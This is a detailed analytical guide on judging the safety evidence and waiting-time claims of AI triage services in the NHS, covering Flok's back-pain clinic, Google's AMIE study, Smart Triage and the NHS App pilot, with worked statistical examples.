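### Comparing with ordinary care, including the wait

GPs and physiotherapists also miss serious conditions. Amie Smith's GP put her pain down to fibromyalgia before Flok's software sent her to hospital. Three misses among an app's patients could be a good or bad result, depending on how many a physiotherapist would have missed among the same patients.

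Flok's software turns away patients with pain in both legs, and people who choose an app tend to be younger and healthier than those who don't. Comparing the patients the software accepted with everyone a physiotherapy department saw would therefore make the app look safer than it is. A fairer comparison would be between everyone offered the app, including those who refused it or whom it rejected, and everyone with back pain in a similar area without the app.

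The most reliable way to judge whether the assessments are safe is to choose at random which GP practices get the tool first. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) recommends trials of this kind. Where random choice is impossible, it suggests recording outcomes for many months before and after the launch, both in practices that get the tool and in matched practices that don't. The paper describes both designs as feasible in general practice but reports that researchers have almost never used them there to test AI triage.

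Any such comparison has to measure time from when the patient asks for help. A physiotherapist who finds 90% of serious conditions still finds them late if patients wait 18 weeks to see her. The table uses invented numbers for 100 people with a serious but slowly developing condition. It assumes that cases missed at assessment come to light at week 30, and that nobody seeks other help in the meantime.

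| Assessment | Found at the assessment | Found at week 30 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, same day | 80 | 20 | 6 weeks |
| Physiotherapist after 2 weeks | 90 | 10 | 4.8 weeks |
| Physiotherapist after 4 weeks | 90 | 10 | 6.6 weeks |
| Physiotherapist after 18 weeks | 90 | 10 | 19.2 weeks |

The app is less accurate than the physiotherapist in every row, but its average delay is shorter once the wait to see her exceeds about three and a half weeks. An evaluation that compared only accuracy would not show this and could lead a commissioner to close a service that was helping.

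The average delay also doesn't show how long some people wait. The app leaves 20 people undiagnosed until week 30, twice as many as the physiotherapist does, and some of them may wait even longer because the app has reassured them. An average measured in weeks is useless for cauda equina syndrome, where hours matter. A provider should therefore report the longest delays as well as the typical ones.

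Waiting also harms people without a serious condition. Patient experts told the committee behind NICE's *Digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* (2024) that quicker support can speed up improvement and make new pain less likely to become long-lasting. Their testimony doesn't quantify the effect, so it would be wrong to credit an app with preventing a particular amount of harm. The evaluation should also compare the app with a quick phone call from a physiotherapist, if the commissioner could pay for one.

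### Figures that do not measure safety

Companies and their NHS partners mostly publish figures that are easier to collect than safety outcomes. In the 2023 staff pilots, according to Health Innovation South East Scotland, every surveyed patient rated the experience with Flok as at least equal to seeing a human physiotherapist, and 57% thought it was better. This is good evidence that those patients liked it, but a woman with an undetected fracture could have given the same rating because she couldn't know what had been missed. People who became too ill to continue may never have filled in the survey.

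A high completion rate also doesn't show that the assessments are safe. HISES reports that the digital clinic fully managed 98% of referred patients in Cambridgeshire, but software that accepted every patient and escalated none would score 100%. If the software missed a patient's infection in week one and she finished her course in week six, she would still count as a success.

An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence that the assessments are safe. To complain, a patient has to learn that something was missed, connect it with an app she may have used months earlier, be well enough to write, and find out whom to write to. If she has died, her family may not know she used the app. Each complaint still deserves a proper investigation, since it may reveal a fault that affects other people.

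In the staff pilots, 86% of participants said their symptoms had improved, but only a comparison group could show how much of that was due to the app. Back pain often gets better on its own, and people tend to seek help when it is at its worst, so many would have reported improvement after six weeks whatever treatment they received.

### What the Lothian pilot has and has not reported

The Lothian patient pilot was the best opportunity so far to go beyond such figures, because NHS Lothian offered Flok's clinic to ordinary patients and its analysts could see what happened to them elsewhere in the health service. The pilot ran from 27 July 2024 to 2 April 2025, according to NHS Lothian's *MSK physio services* (2026).

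More than 600 patients took up the offer, and the software gave an automated triage outcome in over 90% of cases (Smith-Garrett, 2026, *Annual Report 2024-2025*). Most patients referred themselves, followed by those signed up by clinicians and those directed to the app by office staff. In the earlier pilot with NHS staff, 97% of cases received an automated outcome. The rate for patients could be the same or lower, and a lower rate could mean that ordinary patients were harder to assess.

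The evaluation plan was good. The partners intended to measure safety, how much extra care for back pain the patients used during treatment and for three months afterwards, how far the app reduced demand for face-to-face physiotherapy, and how its users differed from people who saw a physiotherapist. But Smith-Garrett reports only that the analysis has begun, that feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", and that the findings will go to the participating practices. HISES called the preliminary results promising but gave no figures.

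The partners do not appear to have published anything on recovery, missed conditions or later hospital visits. The last patients joined in March 2025 and had access for up to six months, so their three months of follow-up should have ended by December 2025. A commissioner considering Flok should ask NHS Lothian for the results directly.

Flok, NHS Lothian and HISES published a small analysis of when patients completed the first 500 appointments. They found that 51.8% were completed outside weekday office hours, and 58.6% among patients in work. This supports the claim that the app is convenient. However, the analysis covered only patients aged 18 to 65, which leaves out the people most likely to have a fracture or cancer, and 13 of its 16 authors worked for Flok.

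It is also unclear which version of the software the patients used. *Digital technologies for managing low back pain*, an independent assessment for NICE (Davies, Malcolm and colleagues, 2023), reports that in November 2023 the clinic had a Class I device and identified specific conditions through a "combination of AI and clinician". Smith-Garrett's report attributes the Lothian pathway to Class IIa software, but the company did not announce its Class IIa certificate until October 2025. The earlier caution that pilot results may come from an older version therefore applies here too.

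Full results alone would not settle whether the assessments are safe. If about 1% of the 600 patients had a serious condition, as NHS Lothian's guide suggests for people who see a GP, there would be about six such cases. With so few, it would be hard to distinguish software that found five from software that found three. But the results would show how often patients needed other care soon afterwards, which nobody outside the partnership knows.

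### What NICE found missing

NICE assessed 12 digital tools for low back pain in an early value assessment, a quick review for promising products with little evidence. It published the guidance, HTE16, in March 2024.

NICE limited Flok to research because its assessors found no clinical or economic evidence for it. This was partly because Flok joined the process late, during the public consultation, and the assessors searched for evidence in November 2023, before the staff pilots had finished. The Lothian patient pilot and the Cambridgeshire service came later. NICE said it would review the guidance within three years, so a new judgement should be due by March 2027.

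The evidence for the other tools was modest. The assessors concentrated on 17 studies, of which five were randomised trials and only five took place in the UK. They suggested that digital tools may improve pain and function when patients use them alongside standard care. None of the comparative data went beyond three months. The studies measured 47 different outcomes, which made the tools very difficult to compare.

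Even the encouraging results may not apply to an autonomous clinic. NICE looked at tools as an addition to standard care, whereas Flok's clinic replaces a physiotherapist for most of its patients. A clinical expert also pointed out that there was no evidence about people who refer themselves, as most of the Lothian patients did. The committee asked that any tool accepting self-referrals have safeguards to identify and escalate red flags.

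NICE's list of gaps is a good starting point for anyone planning an evaluation:

- pain, disability and quality of life, measured with the same questionnaires everywhere (the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire and EQ-5D-5L);
- harmful events related to the tool;
- later use of GPs, physiotherapists and emergency departments;
- how many patients stop, and why;
- whether patients referred themselves, what type of back pain they had, and how severe it was.

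It also calls for data that separate people with sciatica from those without it. This matters for Flok, which treats one-sided sciatica, because an average over both groups could hide poor results in the smaller one.

The committee noted no evidence that any of the tools was unsafe, but nobody had looked for such evidence on Flok. The makers of the five tools that the NHS can already use must confirm to NICE every year that they are generating evidence, but the guidance lets centres already using a research-only tool, such as Flok, continue and only encourages them to collect data. A commissioner can make data collection an obligation in the contract.

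### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Google's AMIE, the medical chatbot whose notes doctors reviewed in the simulation described earlier, has since been tested with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It took their history and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. The study was single-arm, meaning every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group.

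The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study. Of the 140 eligible patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a conversation and 100 finished one. Technical problems and departures from the study plan stopped most of the other 14, and two had to stop because they were pregnant or had a mental health complaint, both of which the study excluded. Two of the 100 missed their doctor's appointment, so the researchers analysed 98.

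A doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen and was told to interrupt if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. No doctor had to interrupt for these reasons. Doctors did speak to patients on three occasions, once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

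Those three remarks are more informative than the absence of interruptions. Two concerned emergencies, and an autonomous service would have had nobody to make the remarks. With 100 conversations, the true rate of such remarks could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%. The study can't show whether any patient would have come to harm without them, because all the patients went on to see a doctor or could easily do so.

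Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE had listed it.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared in AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| Among the first three | 73 (75%) |
| Among the first seven | 88 (90%) |

The 90% figure is for a list of seven possible diagnoses, which does not tell a patient which one she has. It also covers every kind of complaint, so it does not measure sensitivity for dangerous ones. Some of the agreement may also come from doctors following AMIE. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's list first. Where doctors had read the list and completed a survey, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%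 of cases.

Other doctors compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's summary.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge how much the setting helped. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency in practice. Patients knew they were being watched, which may have changed how they behaved. All of them spoke English as their main language and needed a laptop or desktop computer. Half were under 50, although people over 60 make up more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Halfway through, the researchers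 switched to a smaller model because responses were slow, so the 100 conversations did not all test the same model. Google's parent company paid for the study and employs many of its authors.

AMIE became more confident in its diagnoses as each conversation went on, but its accuracy did not rise with its confidence. A service that referred patients to a clinician only when such a model was unsure would therefore miss many of the model's errors.

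Overall, the Boston study suggests that a supervised chatbot is practical for taking histories before an appointment. It gives little support for removing the doctor and calls for larger trials with close human involvement.

### When the public uses a chatbot alone

Without a doctor watching, patients have to give the right information and understand the answer by themselves. In a study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used chatbots identified the right condition only about a third of the time. A chatbot's score on medical questions is therefore a poor guide to what people will learn from talking to it. Brodeur and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that nobody should count on patients to catch an AI's mistakes.

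This result is a greater concern for services built on free conversation than for those where patients answer by pressing buttons. Flok's software decides for patients which condition they have and tells them what to do next. But they still have to recognise their own symptoms in its questions and act on its advice, so tests should have patients use the product at home and take the outcomes from their records.

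Few studies have tested AI triage on real patients in routine general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues examined 22 studies of AI-supported triage from a recent review. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the three on primary care relied on written cases or interviews. Published sensitivities often exceed 75%, but they come mostly from hospital patients and written cases, whereas a back-pain app will assess real patients outside hospital.

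### What a clean record of 2,500 patients could hide

More than 2,500 people used Flok in Cambridgeshire over 12 weeks, according to the Guardian report archived by News Sniffer. Even if somebody had followed up every one of them and found no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 3 in 2,500, or about 1 in 830, by the rule of three. At 100,000 patients a year, that would mean up to 120 serious misses annually.

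The table applies the same calculation to a service that does find misses. Each limit is the highest miss rate consistent with the result at the same 95% standard.

| Serious misses found among 2,500 patients | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 830 |
| 1 | 1 in 530 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 |

The difference between no missed cases and one is small, and a provider that reports one may well be safer than a provider that reports none but checked less carefully.

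For cauda equina syndrome, a clean record here provides little more evidence of safety than it did in the smaller staff pilots, because at the BMJ Best Practice rates there is still a 14% to 37% chance that 2,500 patients include no case.

Incomplete follow-up weakens the result further. If the analyst can trace only 2,000 of the 2,500 patients, the limit rises to about 1 in 670, and that holds only if the missing 500 resemble the others. They may not, since a patient who loses the use of her legs might move in with her daughter and drop out of the records.

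Whether 1 in 830 is acceptable depends on how much the service benefits patients. NICE's early economic model estimated that digital tools used with standard care give each patient an extra 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, or about four days in full health. The model used no data from Flok, so this is only a rough guide. Over 830 patients, that adds up to about 8 years of full health. A 45-year-old left with incontinence and weak legs might lose 30% of her quality of life for 30 years, which is equivalent to losing 9 years of full health. If ordinary care would have prevented that, one such miss per 830 patients would cancel the whole benefit. Most misses would do less damage, and some patients will gain more than four days, but a commissioner still can't dismiss the rate just because it sounds tiny.

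### Accuracy by patient group

Assessments can have good results overall but poor results for some patients. Alamoudi and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical numbers for people who needed urgent care.

| Group | Flagged as urgent | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| White, most deprived | 150 | 30 | 83% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 70 | 20 | 78% |
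| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 55 | 25 | 69% |
| Everyone | 455 | 95 | 83% |

The suggested thresholds for investigation are sensitivity below 80% in any group or a difference of more than five percentage points between groups. The overall sensitivity of 83% would not prompt an investigation, but the software misses nearly a third of urgent cases in the last group and a tenth in the first. Breaking results down by ethnicity and deprivation together shows the full gap, while using either alone would show only part of it.

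Such gaps can arise in several ways. Alamoudi and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of past care as a measure of illness. It under-triaged Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Developers often build models from data that include few older people, whose illnesses may not look typical. Software that reads free text can misinterpret dialect or limited English.

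A rule-based engine like Flok's avoids some of these problems because it treats identical answers identically, but its accuracy can still differ between groups because patients answer the questions differently. An older man with an enlarged prostate may have had trouble urinating for years and tap "no" when the app asks about new trouble, although it has got worse. A woman who has leaked urine since childbirth may do the same. Someone who reads English slowly may pick the shortest option. A question that works for a fit 30-year-old can fail for each of these patients in a different way. A commissioner therefore needs accuracy figures by age, sex, language and deprivation, even when the engine never asks about any of them.

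The last group in the table has only 80 urgent cases, so although its measured sensitivity is 69%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 78%. If 1% of back-pain patients have a serious condition, finding 80 such cases in one group would take 8,000 patients from that group. No single area will have that many for years, so the manufacturer should pool results from all its NHS customers and give each of them the combined figures.

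Meanwhile, the provider can get an early warning by breaking down its routine monitoring figures, such as abandoned assessments and early A&E visits, by patient group. It can also have a physiotherapist ask patients the red-flag questions aloud, and compare how often each group's spoken answers differ from the ones they tapped. Fifty people from each group would be enough to reveal a question that many of them misunderstand.

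### A minimum safety dataset

A commissioner should ask for at least the following, which builds on the evidence gaps NICE identified and the groups Alamoudi and colleagues recommend. The time limits are suggestions.

| Item | What to record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | Numbers accepted, sent elsewhere, passed to a clinician and lost partway; how they were referred; software version | Monthly |
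| Serious conditions | Each diagnosis of fracture, infection, cancer or cauda equina syndrome, whether the software accepted the patient or not | At 3 months; at 12 months for cancer |
| Misses | Clinicians' judgement on whether the signs were present at the assessment | Within a month of each diagnosis |
| Delay | Time from asking for help to diagnosis and to treatment, including the longest | With each diagnosis |
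| Complications | Emergency surgery, lasting weakness or incontinence, hospital admission, death | At 3 and 12 months |
| Recovery | Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire and EQ-5D-5L scores, with the share of patients who replied | At the start, 3 months and 12 months |
| Other care | GP, physiotherapy and A&E visits, and scans | At 2 weeks and 3 months |
| Follow-up | Share of patients whose records the analyst could trace | With every report |
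| Comparison | The same items for similar patients without the app, from the day they asked for help | At 3 and 12 months |
| Patient groups | Every item by age, sex, main language, ethnicity and deprivation, and by sciatica or none | Every six months, pooled across areas |

The provider should report counts as well as percentages. It should also set the definition of a miss before launch, so that nobody can narrow it after seeing the results.

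Most of the work is getting access to the records, because the clinical review is short. If 1% of 2,500 patients have a serious condition, there are about 25 cases to judge, and two clinicians who each spend half an hour on every case would need 25 hours in total. The agreement to share hospital and GP data, which the service needs from its first day, often takes months.

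## Judging whether waiting times really fell

Health managers buy these services mainly to shorten waits, and the published reductions in waits are large. A waiting list is the number of people waiting, and a waiting time is how long a person waits. The two usually move together, but a service can cut one without the other, and press reports often confuse them. The table lists the three best-known British claims.

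| Service | What fell | Who measured it | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flok's back-pain clinic, Cambridgeshire | Back-pain list or wait, by 55%; waits for all musculoskeletal conditions, by 44% | The NHS trust and Flok | 12 weeks from February 2025 | The start of the pilot |
| Smart Triage at the Groves practice, New Malden | Wait for a pre-bookable appointment, from 11 days to 3 | Unity Insights, an outside evaluator, with NHS funding | October 2023 to February 2024 | The same practice beforehand |
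| AI triage tool in the NHS App, Sussex | People queuing on the phone, by 29% | NHS England, in an unpublished evaluation | December 2025 to April 2026 | The same months a year earlier |

Each evaluation compared a site's waiting times with its own earlier ones, so anything else that changed there at the same time could explain part of the fall.

### Cambridgeshire in 2025

Reports differ on whether waiting times or the waiting list fell by 55%. The summary of Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list* describes a fall in waiting times, but the article itself describes a fall in the waiting list. HISES wrote of "waits" and the BBC of waiting lists. Mike Passfield, the trust's deputy director, spoke of cutting back-pain waiting lists by over 50%, so the figure more likely refers to the list. The Guardian report archived by News Sniffer attributes the 55%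 figure to Flok and only the 44% figure to the trust.

The 44% is clearly a fall in waiting time, from about 18 weeks to under 10. It covers every musculoskeletal condition, and it isn't due to Flok alone, because during the same weeks the trust also ran community assessment days and "superclinics" as part of a GIRFT programme to speed up access.

According to McMillan (2025), in *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients*, Flok claims credit for the whole 55% fall in the back-pain list on the grounds that its clinic was the only measure aimed specifically at back pain. But people with back pain presumably went to the superclinics too. If back pain made up 40% of the trust's list, a 55% fall in that part would shorten the whole list by 22%. For the whole list to fall by 44%, the rest (knees, shoulders and so on) would have had to shrink by about 37%. Flok could have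 caused some of that by giving physiotherapists more time for those patients. But if the superclinics caused much of it, they probably shortened the back-pain list as well.

A commissioner should also ask whether the ten-week average includes the app's patients, who did not wait. If 44% of patients go to the app on the day they ask and the other 56% still wait 18 weeks, the average is about ten weeks, even though nobody in the physiotherapists' queue is seen any sooner. The trust may well have left the app's patients out, but the press reports don't make this clear.

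Flok's figure of 856 clinician hours saved a month comes to about 2,360 hours over 12 weeks, or 57 minutes for each of the 2,500 patients. That is roughly the length of a first physiotherapy appointment and a follow-up, so the figure looks like an estimate of the appointments patients would otherwise have had, rather than a record of how clinicians spent their time. It would be too high if some patients would have recovered while waiting or never asked to see a physiotherapist.

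McMillan reports that 78% of patients rated their experience as good or very good, which beat the targets set at the start, and that 80% found it equivalent to or better than face-to-face physiotherapy. These ratings are good but lower than in the 2023 staff pilots, where every patient surveyed rated Flok at least equal to a human physiotherapist. The return rate is also lower than the ratings would suggest. If about 20% thought the app was worse than a physiotherapist and fewer than 2% went back to one, some people who would have preferred a physiotherapist either stayed with the app or gave up. Those who gave up may be in the 98% whom Flok counts as fully managed.

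McMillan dates the pilot from the beginning of February to the end of May, about 17 weeks, but every account gives results for 12 weeks. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a later start in some places. Weekly figures for the whole period would resolve the discrepancy and show whether the list was already falling before the app was introduced.

The trust's later contract, on Find a Tender, let Flok accept patients until 31 March 2026, and the trust published an award notice for an "MSK AI Service" that same month (Find Tender's *MSK AI Service* (2026)). The trust should therefore have about 20 months of waiting-list figures since the launch, which would be far better evidence than the first 12 weeks.

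### The Groves practice in 2023 and 2024

The Groves Medical Centre uses Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health. Patients answer questions online, and the software decides how urgent the problem is and offers suitable appointments, which patients book themselves. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports that the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement. Smart Triage therefore comes closer to autonomous triage than the NHS App pilot did.

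The fall from 11 days to 3 applies only to pre-bookable appointments. The practice used to give 62% of patients an appointment on the same day, and under the new system it gave one to 19%. If same-day patients count as waiting zero days, the averages are roughly:

| | Same-day patients | Pre-bookable patients | Average wait for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62%, no wait | 38%, 11 days | 4.2 days |
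| After | 19%, no wait | 81%, 3 days | 2.4 days |

The average wait fell by about 42%, which is a real improvement but much less than the 73% the evaluation reports for pre-bookable appointments. Most patients used to be seen on the day they asked, and most now wait a few days. This change is good if the patients who lost same-day appointments did not need them and the practice used the time for people who had been waiting 11 days. Waiting times cannot show whether the software rated some of those who lost same-day appointments as less urgent than they were, which would make the change a bad one.

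Later publicity omitted the qualification. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* describes the same result as a cut in "wait times for an appointment" from 11 days to 3.

The practice also delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone, while its GPs went from 10-minute to 15-minute appointments. If every consultation had become 50% longer, the practice would have needed 62% more clinical time (1.08 × 1.5). GPs may have stopped triaging by phone, and nurses or pharmacists may have taken more of the appointments. A manager hoping to copy the result needs to know which of these changes freed the time, because a practice whose GPs do little phone triage has less time to gain.

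Griffiths reports that 70% fewer patients needed a repeat appointment, which could matter more than the wait. If that lasts, it reduces demand, whereas a change to the booking system mostly rearranges it. Five months at one practice is too short to show whether it will last. The evaluation covered the winter, though, when GP practices are usually busiest, so the season probably didn't make the results look better.

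### The Sussex phone queue

Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice with 23,000 patients on four sites, ran the first trial of the NHS App's AI triage tool. NHS England announced in July 2026 that the number of people queuing on the phone had fallen by 29%. The health secretary then told LBC that the trial had cut the volume of calls in the 8am rush by about a third, which is a different measure from the number of people queuing.

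The average number of people in a phone queue depends on how many call and how long each waits. If 200 people call in an hour and each waits six minutes, about 20 are queuing at any moment. A 29% fall, to about 14, could mean that calls dropped to 142 an hour and the wait stayed at six minutes. It could also mean that calls stayed at 200 and the wait dropped to just over four minutes because the practice put another receptionist on the phones.

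NHS England has not published the evaluation. According to *Statistics, claims and AI* from Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that has criticised the claim, NHS England's press office told journalists that the figure compares monthly averages from the practice's phone system for December 2024 to April 2025 and December 2025 to April 2026. Using the same months in both years is sensible because it removes most of the seasonal effect. The newsletter's writers have asked for the full report and the definition of "queuing". Their earlier post, *Miracles happen*, pointed out that no public information shows whether staffing changed or whether the reduction lasted.

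Part of the 29% change might have happened without any AI, because the way patients contact GPs was also changing over the year between the two periods that NHS England compared. Patients across England have been moving from the phone to online forms. Henrys's *More people than ever using internet instead of phone to contact GPs* reports an autumn survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 43.3% of people had last contacted their practice online and 40.5% by phone, compared with 42.3% and 41.3% a month earlier. The national GP contract also required practices to keep their online request forms open throughout the working day from October 2025, which falls between the two periods.

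Practices have cut phone calls by similar amounts or more with online forms that clinicians read. At Hassengate Medical Centre in Essex, calls fell by 25% after the practice began taking all requests this way, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI, cloud and CMS* (2025). At a practice using eConsult's forms, calls fell by 59%, from 2,190 in one week of April 2024 to 908 in a similar week a year later. The average wait for an answer fell by only 18%, from 2.37 to 1.95 minutes (eConsult's *Transformation through Digital Total Triage* (2025)). Both are single practices, and eConsult sells the forms used in the second. Their results still suggest that a commissioner should compare the AI tool with an ordinary online form as well as with the phone.

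A shorter phone queue may also only mean that patients are waiting somewhere else. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the practice then phones or texts the patient with the next step. The patient's wait runs from sending the request to hearing from the practice, and then to the appointment. A woman who spent 12 minutes on hold last year and now waits five hours for a text may well prefer this, since she can get on with her day, but NHS England's figure does not measure her five-hour wait.

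The government could have avoided most of this doubt by publishing its working. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, expects public bodies to give the source, strengths and limitations of any figure they use publicly. It said so in a letter about earlier NHS App figures.

### The Oxford-led evaluation

The University of Oxford is leading a more thorough study at the same practice from March 2026 to August 2027, under Catherine Pope, a professor of medical sociology. It is funded by a £709,630 grant from the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Patients describe their symptoms by text chat through the NHS App, and the system adds a score for how complex their medical history is, based on their health records. Two people with the same cough can therefore get different priority if one has heart failure.

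The researchers plan to examine whether the system shortens waits for same-day care, whether patients see the same clinician more often, and whether the system is worth the money. They will also use surveys, interviews and workshops to find out what patients and staff think of it. Waits for same-day care are a much better measure than time spent in a phone queue, because they cover what happens after the request goes in.

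The study is a limited test of the 29% claim. It adds medical history to the triage, so it may be testing a different tool from the one that produced the figure. Visiba, the company that makes the triage software, is a partner in the project. The project's page on the University of Oxford site describes rolling the system out in general practices across Surrey and Sussex, which would be a better test than using one practice, but it mentions no comparison practices without the system. If there are none, the researchers will have the same problem as NHS England in separating the tool's effect from other changes.

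A separate nine-month evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, also based partly at Oxford, relies on reviews of published research, interviews and workshops. It should help explain how practices use AI triage but will not measure waits. A third study follows practices that use Patchs, another triage tool, some with its AI on and some with it off. Syfrah (2025), a site that lists registered trials, gives the study's target as 226,821 participants. The study has a comparison group, but its main outcome is how accurately the AI sorts requests, and the practices were not randomly allocated.

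### How a list can shrink without better care

| Cause | What happens | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving patients in one go | The trust invites everyone suitable on the list to use the app in the first week | The list week by week, with the number moved |
| List cleaning | The trust messages everyone waiting and removes those who no longer need care or don't reply | Removals by reason, and how many people rejoin |
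| Season | Fewer people ask for help in some months | Referrals in the same weeks of earlier years |
| Extra staff | Weekend clinics or temporary staff see more patients | Appointments delivered each week, by type of clinic |
| Late returns | Patients finish the app's course still in pain and rejoin the queue after the evaluation ends | Contacts with a GP or physiotherapist in the following six months |

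Moving patients to an app in one go is legitimate, and they may be glad of it, but the gain is partly a one-off. If a trust moves 300 of the 1,000 people on its list on the first day, the list falls by 30% before anyone has been treated. That fall does not show what will happen next month, which depends on whether the app keeps taking enough new patients. Flok's later contract in Cambridgeshire allows such transfers, so some of its effect there probably came from them.

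List cleaning can also be legitimate, because some people on any long list have recovered, paid for private treatment or moved away. Messages asking whether patients still want their appointment can shorten a list by a tenth. But the trust does harm when it removes people who didn't reply because they had changed their phone number or couldn't read the message. Even the closely watched national figures for hospital waits are unclear about removals. The Office for Statistics Regulation found in March 2026 that they still met its standards, but asked NHS England to be more open about people who leave the list without a recorded treatment. A company's percentage for one community physiotherapy list has had no such review.

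### The list that rose when the app was off

Evidence from an earlier trial seems to point the other way. Flok ran the trial at Cambridge University Hospitals in 2023, and *AI physiotherapy app halves NHS back pain waits in pilot scheme* (Salmon, 2025) reports that waiting lists for in-person appointments increased by more than 50% when the AI clinic was not in use.

If the waiting list fell when the app started, rose when it stopped and fell again when it came back, that would be fairly persuasive evidence that the app had been taking patients who would otherwise have joined the queue, because coincidence would have to explain all three changes.

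Salmon's account gives the rise but not the number of people waiting, the length of the period or what happened at similar hospitals. A short list can have a large percentage increase, since going from 20 people to 31 is a rise of 55%. A list can also grow quickly for reasons unrelated to the app's closure. If referrals exceed appointments by ten a week, a list of 200 reaches 300 in ten weeks. The trial may have caused part of the rise if posters and emails about the app encouraged people with long-standing back pain to ask for help, and they joined the ordinary queue once the app closed. If some of the new arrivals were patients whom the app had not helped, the increase would count against it.

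The Cambridge result suggests that the app absorbed demand while it was running. It does not show whether patients recovered, and it cannot be used to predict how much a waiting list will grow when a contract ends. Commissioners should still plan for some growth, because a service that has moved its physiotherapists to other work cannot bring them back in a week.

### A worked example

Suppose a physiotherapy service has 1,000 people waiting, receives 100 referrals a week and has 90 first appointments a week. The list grows by ten a week, so after 12 weeks it stands at 1,120. Now suppose an AI service takes 40 of the 100 new patients each week, and a share of them, *r*, return to the human queue. After 12 weeks, the list is

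1,000 + 12 × (100 − 40 + 40*r* − 90) = 640 + 480*r*

The list is about 650 if 2% return (*r* = 0.02) and 760 if 25% return. Dividing the list by the number of weekly appointments gives the approximate wait for someone joining at that point, provided the service sees people in order. The starting wait is 1,000 ÷ 90, or 11.1 weeks.

| After 12 weeks | People waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,120 | 12.4 weeks |
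| AI, 2% return | 650 | 7.2 weeks |
| AI, 25% return | 760 | 8.4 weeks |
| AI, 2% return, but 10 of its 40 weekly patients would never have joined the queue | 770 | 8.6 weeks |
| AI, 2% return, but physiotherapists manage only 80 appointments a week | 770 | 9.6 weeks |
| No AI, 30 extra appointments a week | 760 | 6.3 weeks |

Even with a quarter of its patients returning, the AI service leaves 360 fewer people waiting than there would have been without it, so a high return rate weakens the case for the service but does not defeat it. A simple before-and-after comparison can also understate the service's effect. With 2% of patients returning, the waiting list ends 35% shorter than it started, but 42% shorter than it would have been without the service, because it would otherwise have grown.

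The fourth row allows for extra demand. An app with no queue will attract some people who would have put up with their back pain rather than wait 11 weeks. Treating them may be worthwhile, but it doesn't shorten the queue, so a provider that counts every app patient as one fewer on the list exaggerates the app's effect.

In the fifth row, the app takes the straightforward cases and leaves the physiotherapists with harder ones that need longer appointments. Passfield described the Cambridgeshire pilot as freeing clinicians to concentrate on complex patients, so this is likely to happen to some degree. The list is the same length as in the row above, but people wait a week longer.

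Thirty extra appointments a week shorten the list as much as the AI does with a 25% return rate, and they shorten the wait by more while they continue. If they stop after 12 weeks, the wait for the 760 people still on the list goes back to 8.4 weeks. John Cowman, chief executive of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, argued in the Guardian report on Cambridgeshire that recruitment freezes are keeping graduate physiotherapists out of NHS jobs. A commissioner judging whether the AI is good value should therefore work out how many appointments the same money would have bought.

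The timing of returns can mislead as much as their number. The formula assumes that patients who return do so at once, but a patient on a six-week course would probably finish it first. In that case, only those who started in the first six weeks could have come back by the end of week 12, so a true return rate of 25% would have added 60 people to the list instead of 120, bringing it to 700. If patients waited three months before asking again, none would have returned and the list would be 640, the same as if the app had helped everybody.

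That matters for the Cambridgeshire figure of fewer than 2%, since reports don't give the trust's cut-off for counting. In the 2023 staff pilots, 14% of participants reported no improvement, and some of them probably asked to see somebody eventually. The 25% in the example is deliberately pessimistic, but the true long-term rate could easily be several times the published one.

### Designing a fair comparison

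The simplest improvement is to compare the results with those of a similar area that doesn't use the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waits in the area with the app fall from 18 weeks to 10, while waits in a neighbouring area that ran the same superclinics fall from 18 to 13. The superclinics and the season probably account for about five of the eight weeks, and the evaluators can reasonably credit the other three to the app. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It depends on waits in the two areas having followed similar trends before the app arrived, so the evaluators should plot at least a year of earlier figures for both.

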